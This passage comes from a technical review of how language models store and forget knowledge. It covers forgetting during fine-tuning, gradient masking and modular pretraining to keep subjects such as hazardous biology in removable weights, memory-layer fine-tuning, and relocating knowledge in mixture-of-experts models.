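The models learned Korean at least as well with these output weights frozen. In the Qwen model, which uses one matrix for both kinds of embedding, freezing random rows prevented only 12% of the forgetting and slowed learning by 4.5%. Freezing the weights with the smallest gradients in the same matrix prevented 43% of the forgetting without slowing learning. Han and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for each setting, so these results are much better evidence about location than the experiments on core weights. A sixth model, Pythia-160M,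 collapsed at its best learning rate for Korean, and no freeze of its output embeddings helped. At a lower rate it behaved like the others.

These rows move because of how the loss and the optimiser interact. For a token t, the gradient of its output row is

(p_t − 1)h if t is the correct next token, and p_t h otherwise

where p_t is the probability the model gives the token and h is the final vector before the output matrix. A token that never occurs in the Korean text is never the correct one, so every step pushes its score down slightly. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ then produces a step about 99% as large as the learning rate, almost the same as a gradient of 10⁻³ would. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the first step shrinks to 1% of the learning rate, while the second is still 91%.

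Raising ε for the output matrix alone prevented 39 to 68% of forgetting in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights, and did not impair learning. Combining this with replay prevented 80% in the Qwen model. However, editing the matrix's rows after training recovered less than 5% of what the model had lost, perhaps because the rest of the network had adapted to their new values. Editing a set of weights after training may therefore not reverse forgetting, even if protecting them during training would have prevented it. This could limit repair methods such as ACT, which transfers selected channels to restore lost abilities.

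Where forgetting occurred depended on the training data. When Han and colleagues trained two Pythia models on Alpaca's English instructions, freezing the output embeddings prevented less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 28% and 40% in the two models, but also reduced learning by 6% and 4%. With a Korean version of Alpaca, raising ε for the output matrix prevented 30% and 33%, yet freezing the whole matrix prevented none. Freezing it also stops the rows for Korean tokens from learning, which may force larger changes in other weights. Freezing attention prevented 43% and 30% with almost no effect on learning, so the output embeddings are not the only place forgetting can occur.

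### Where the accounts conflict

The findings of Kaplan and colleagues and of Han and colleagues are fairly consistent. The factual questions used familiar English vocabulary, and in both studies training on text with familiar vocabulary caused forgetting mainly through the feed-forward layers. When the new text leaves out much of the old vocabulary, the output embeddings also become an important source of forgetting.

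The core-region account is harder to reconcile with either. Zhang and colleagues attribute forgetting to large changes in the weights that matter most to many languages. But Kaplan and colleagues could change every weight with little forgetting as long as the data contained no new facts. When it did contain new facts, protecting weights according to importance helped only slightly. However, Kaplan and colleagues measured recall of facts, while Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on other languages. Freezing the weights that every language needs could keep a model fluent in Chinese without stopping it from confusing Milan with an invented town.

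Han and colleagues did measure the loss on ordinary text, and traced much of the forgetting to weights with very small gradients. They computed these gradients on the new text, so a weight could have a tiny gradient on Korean and still be important for English. Their groups of weights therefore do not correspond to the core region, and they did not test freezing that region. Both accounts could be true if large steps in the core region disrupt the whole model at high learning rates, while rare tokens' output rows drift even at rates that suit the rest of the network.

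Repeating Zhang and colleagues' Arabic experiment would be a good way to separate the two effects, since Arabic text contains few English or Chinese tokens. One copy of the model could train with the core region frozen, another with a random 5% frozen, and a third with a higher ε for the output matrix. Comparing all three at the same Arabic perplexity, with the best learning rate for each, would show how much of the forgetting each change prevents.

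## Training models to keep knowledge in chosen weights

A developer can reserve some weights for a subject before or during training, and control which weights learn from which text. Freezing, pruning and ablation, by contrast, start from a model in which any weight could have learned from any text. The developer can test the design by removing the reserved weights, without first searching for weights specific to the subject. Such a search could itself create the specificity. The design can still fail if the other weights also learn the subject, or if the reserved weights learn it badly.

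### Selective gradient masking

Much of this work builds on *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). Gradient routing multiplies the gradients during training by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, that depends on the text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, to produce a model that lacks knowledge of a chosen subject, such as dangerous biology, even when the labels miss some of the relevant text. This method reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for that subject and treats three kinds of text differently.

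| Text | Weights active | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as general | All except the reserved ones | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For text labelled as target, the training code computes every gradient, then sets those of the general weights to zero before the optimiser updates the model. Training on text labelled as general with the reserved weights left out teaches the model to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

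Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-weight model trained on simple stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, and left some of the Spanish text unlabelled to imitate an imperfect classifier. They compared this with data filtering, which drops all the text labelled as Spanish. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had seen none, while the filtered model had learned more. The masked model was slightly worse at English than the filtered model, at about the level the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

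They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the general weights. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After removal, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, and in the largest model it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

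All these models are tiny. English and Spanish also share few words, so they should be easier to separate than biology and medicine. The leakage figures may be too low as well. In their other tests, Shilov and colleagues adjusted the losses so that a model would not seem to lack knowledge of Spanish merely because it gave Spanish words very low probabilities, but they did not do this when they measured leakage.

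### Why unlabelled text trains the reserved weights

Training on unlabelled Spanish text can change every weight, but most of what the model learns from it ends up in the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues called this absorption. A model with two weights illustrates how absorption could work.

Suppose a prediction is g + 3r, where g is a general weight and r is a reserved weight whose neuron already responds strongly to Spanish. The correct value is 10, and the loss is ½(g + 3r − 10)². Labelled text has raised r to 3 while g has stayed at zero, so the prediction is 9. On an unlabelled example, the gradient for r is three times as large as the gradient for g. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises r to 3.3 and g to 0.1, and the prediction becomes 10. Setting r to zero afterwards reduces the prediction to 0.1. Without the labelled text, both weights would have started at zero, and the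 same step would have raised g to 1. In a filtered model with no reserved weight, g would have to reach 10 to give the correct prediction.

Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect by switching off all masking and measuring gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the general weights, and English text did the opposite. But the general weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so size alone can't explain why they learned so little Spanish. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients also matters.

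Absorption also depends on reasonably consistent labels. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) reserves neurons for passages that recur in the training data and gives each passage an identifier that determines which of these neurons it uses. The method isolated memorised text in models of several sizes, but became less effective when half the identifiers were noisy. Mislabelling a passage is worse than leaving it unlabelled because a wrong identifier sends it to the wrong neurons.

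### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned each article a single subject, so articles labeled as medicine or chemistry could still contain some biology. A weak filter dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment.

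The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of article equally well. A high figure means successful removal for biology articles and unwanted damage for all others.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

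The filtered models did better than an ordinary one on general subjects because they trained on additional general text in the steps that filtering freed. Shilov and colleagues report the penalty from masking as 5% in this analysis and 6% in their summary. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter did, but it also removed much more knowledge of related subjects than the weak filter did.

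To test whether the models had lost their knowledge of biology, the researchers fine-tuned them on an equal mix of biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. The masked model needed 92 million biology tokens, the same as the strictly filtered one, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal representations, needed only 13 million. The masked model's slightly weaker general ability does not explain its resistance to relearning, because it relearned biology about as slowly as a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early at the same level of general ability.

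However, the reserved weights had not learned biology well. Even before they were removed, the model predicted biology articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute could have. The design was therefore better at keeping biology out of the general weights than at storing it in the reserved ones. In a looser version, Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text change the embeddings and down-projections too. The compute shortfall before removal shrank to 30%, but removal was less complete, at 88%.

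In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) got closer to storing a subject in its own weights, using models of up to 5 billion weights. They added small feed-forward modules to every layer for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In their 800-million-weight model, text on one of these subjects always trained its own module, and trained the shared weights about half the time. Switching modules on and off gave nearly the same results as training a separate filtered model for each combination. The modules also worked when all four were on, a combination that never occurred with labelled text during training.

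When every text was labelled, adding LoRA updates to a frozen general model separated the subjects about as well as the modules did. The modules were clearly better when half the text was unlabelled. In that case, the model with its modules off predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. The 60% may not all be leakage, because a model also learns from general text much of what it needs to predict an article about viruses.

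The modular models stayed close to filtered ones at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though there was only one run each at 2 and 5 billion. All the text in these runs was labelled, so the runs don't show whether leakage from unlabelled text keeps falling in larger models.

### Separate weights for rare facts

Developers can also reserve weights to help a model remember more. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) combined a small model that is always in use, the anchor, with a large bank of extra feed-forward neurons. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 clusters, split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the split until there were four levels. In the main experiments, each cluster at the first three levels had its own block of neurons. For a question about polonium, the model might load the blocks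 for science, chemistry and the heavy elements. An anchor with 160 million weights loads about 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion for each question.

The anchor learns from every document, while a block learns only from documents in its cluster. A third-level block therefore learns from about one document in 4,096, all on similar topics, so unrelated text can't overwrite what it has learned. Training uses no labels to mark which facts are rare.

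Adding neurons could improve a model regardless of what they store, so as a control, Pouransari and colleagues trained a generic block of the same size and used it for every question. The table compares average scores on two groups of benchmarks, one that depends on specific knowledge and one that depends more on common knowledge and reading.

| Anchor size | Specific, generic block | Specific, matching blocks | Common, generic block | Common, matching blocks |
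|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 35.7% | 40.3% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| 410 million | 41.8% | 45.9% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 51.3% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Loading the matching memory blocks raised scores by about 4 points on specific knowledge and less than 1 point on common knowledge. The gain was largest for rare facts. The 1.4-billion-weight model scored 17% on the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned elements without the memory blocks and 83% with them.

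In the 410-million-weight model, blocking access to the most relevant sixteenth of the bank reduced accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. These facts were therefore mostly in the blocks rather than the anchor. The test covered only this task, so it doesn't show how much unrelated knowledge also became unavailable.

### Updating only the relevant memory slots

A memory layer divides knowledge into much smaller pieces. It is a large table of slots, each with a key vector and a value vector. The layer turns a token's vector into a query, finds the slots whose keys match it best, and combines their values into its output. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.3-billion-weight model in which a memory layer with a million slots replaced one feed-forward block. Each of the layer's four heads reads 32 slots per token.

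Training every slot that a new text uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar and other general tasks. Sparse memory fine-tuning therefore trains only the slots most specific to the new text. It ranks them by

score = (share of the new batch's reads) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and b is the number of those batches that read the slot. With 1,000 general batches, a slot that all of them read scores zero, however often the new text reads it. A slot that accounts for 0.5% of the new reads and appears in only 9 general batches scores 0.023, so training would update this one first.

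Lin and colleagues used sparse memory fine-tuning to teach the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, updating 500 memory slots at a time. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a test of other facts, fell by 11%. It fell by 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning, though neither method taught the model more of the new facts. Some of the gap arose because sparse memory fine-tuning used plain gradient descent, while the other two methods used AdamW. The model still forgot less with sparse memory fine-tuning when all three methods used AdamW.

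This model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) instead replaced feed-forward blocks with memory layers in a finished 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model, and found that the best rule for choosing slots depended on the task. A follow-up, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, May 2026), compared two methods, one that replaced the blocks and one that kept them and added memory layers beside them. It trained the same Qwen model on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions with four options each. The rows for memory layers use a rule that picks slots the model reads unusually often compared with general text.

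| Method | MedMCQA | Perplexity on Wikipedia | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory added | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Memory in place of feed-forward blocks | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Adding memory caused almost no forgetting, but the model learned only about half as much as with the other methods. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how much LoRA had forgotten when it reached 36.9%, so part of its greater forgetting may reflect greater learning. A variant of the memory method that reached 37.8% on MedMCQA also lost more on TriviaQA, falling to 22.3%. Replacing the feed-forward blocks gained a point on MedMCQA but did badly on every other measure, presumably because it discarded knowledge that the new layers could not quickly relearn.

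New tasks can also interfere with each other inside the memory. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, studied this in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large model with a pretrained table of 320 million rows. Sequences of two or three tokens determine which rows the model reads. Wu taught the model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, and changed only the rows that each language's training examples used.

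General ability hardly changed. The model solved as many programming problems as before, and its loss on mathematics solutions fell by 0.01. But its loss on the languages it had learned earlier rose by 0.31 on average, about as much as when Wu trained a single LoRA update on all seven languages in turn (0.30). When Wu merged a fresh LoRA update into the model after each language, the rise was only 0.16. The table also learned the harder languages less well. Each language shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with earlier ones, so later training could overwrite those rows. Wu ran each method only once, and LoRA trained far more parameters, but the results suggest that separating new knowledge from general ability is easier than separating new tasks from each other.

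### Moving knowledge in an ordinary model

These experiments show that a transformer can keep its knowledge of a subject or a set of rare facts largely in chosen weights and still work well. They don't show that ordinary training separates knowledge this way. Absorption may contribute to the unplanned specialisation in mixture-of-experts models, since weights that already respond to a subject would tend to learn more about it. But ordinary training doesn't stop other weights from learning the subject too.

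In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (October 2026) tried to impose the separation on three mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained. They added eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts the models used more for hazardous text than for general text. They then weakened the originals and continued training, letting hazardous text change only the new experts and general text only the old ones. Extra penalties trained the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. After this training, they deleted the new experts.

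The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. The clean-up step applied RMU to some of the remaining weights.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The cleaned model after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

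Deleting the new experts removed only 16 to 35% of the original score above chance, so most of the knowledge needed for the test was still in the original weights. The new experts did have a particular role, because deleting the same number of random experts from Intern-S2 after relocation left its score at 78.9%.

This is good evidence that knowledge of hazardous biology is not confined to a few experts in ordinary models. It doesn't show how thoroughly mixed the knowledge is, because Jin and colleagues froze attention and several other parts of the models during relocation, so anything stored there could not move. The training also didn't directly remove hazardous biology from the old experts. It was only meant to fade gradually as they trained on general text, and longer training might have moved more.

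The losses that did occur also point to some mixing. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU but accounted for 57 to 75% of the cleaned models' drop in score.

The last row of the table suggests that the clean-up mostly hid the remaining knowledge. The fine-tuning data excluded life-science material, yet in two of the three models the score returned almost exactly to its level before the clean-up. Jin and colleagues got better results by putting the new experts back during fine-tuning and deleting them afterwards, which left scores of 41 to 55%. This protects a model only while its developer still has the new experts. Anyone who downloads the released model would have to fine-tune it without them, as in the last row.
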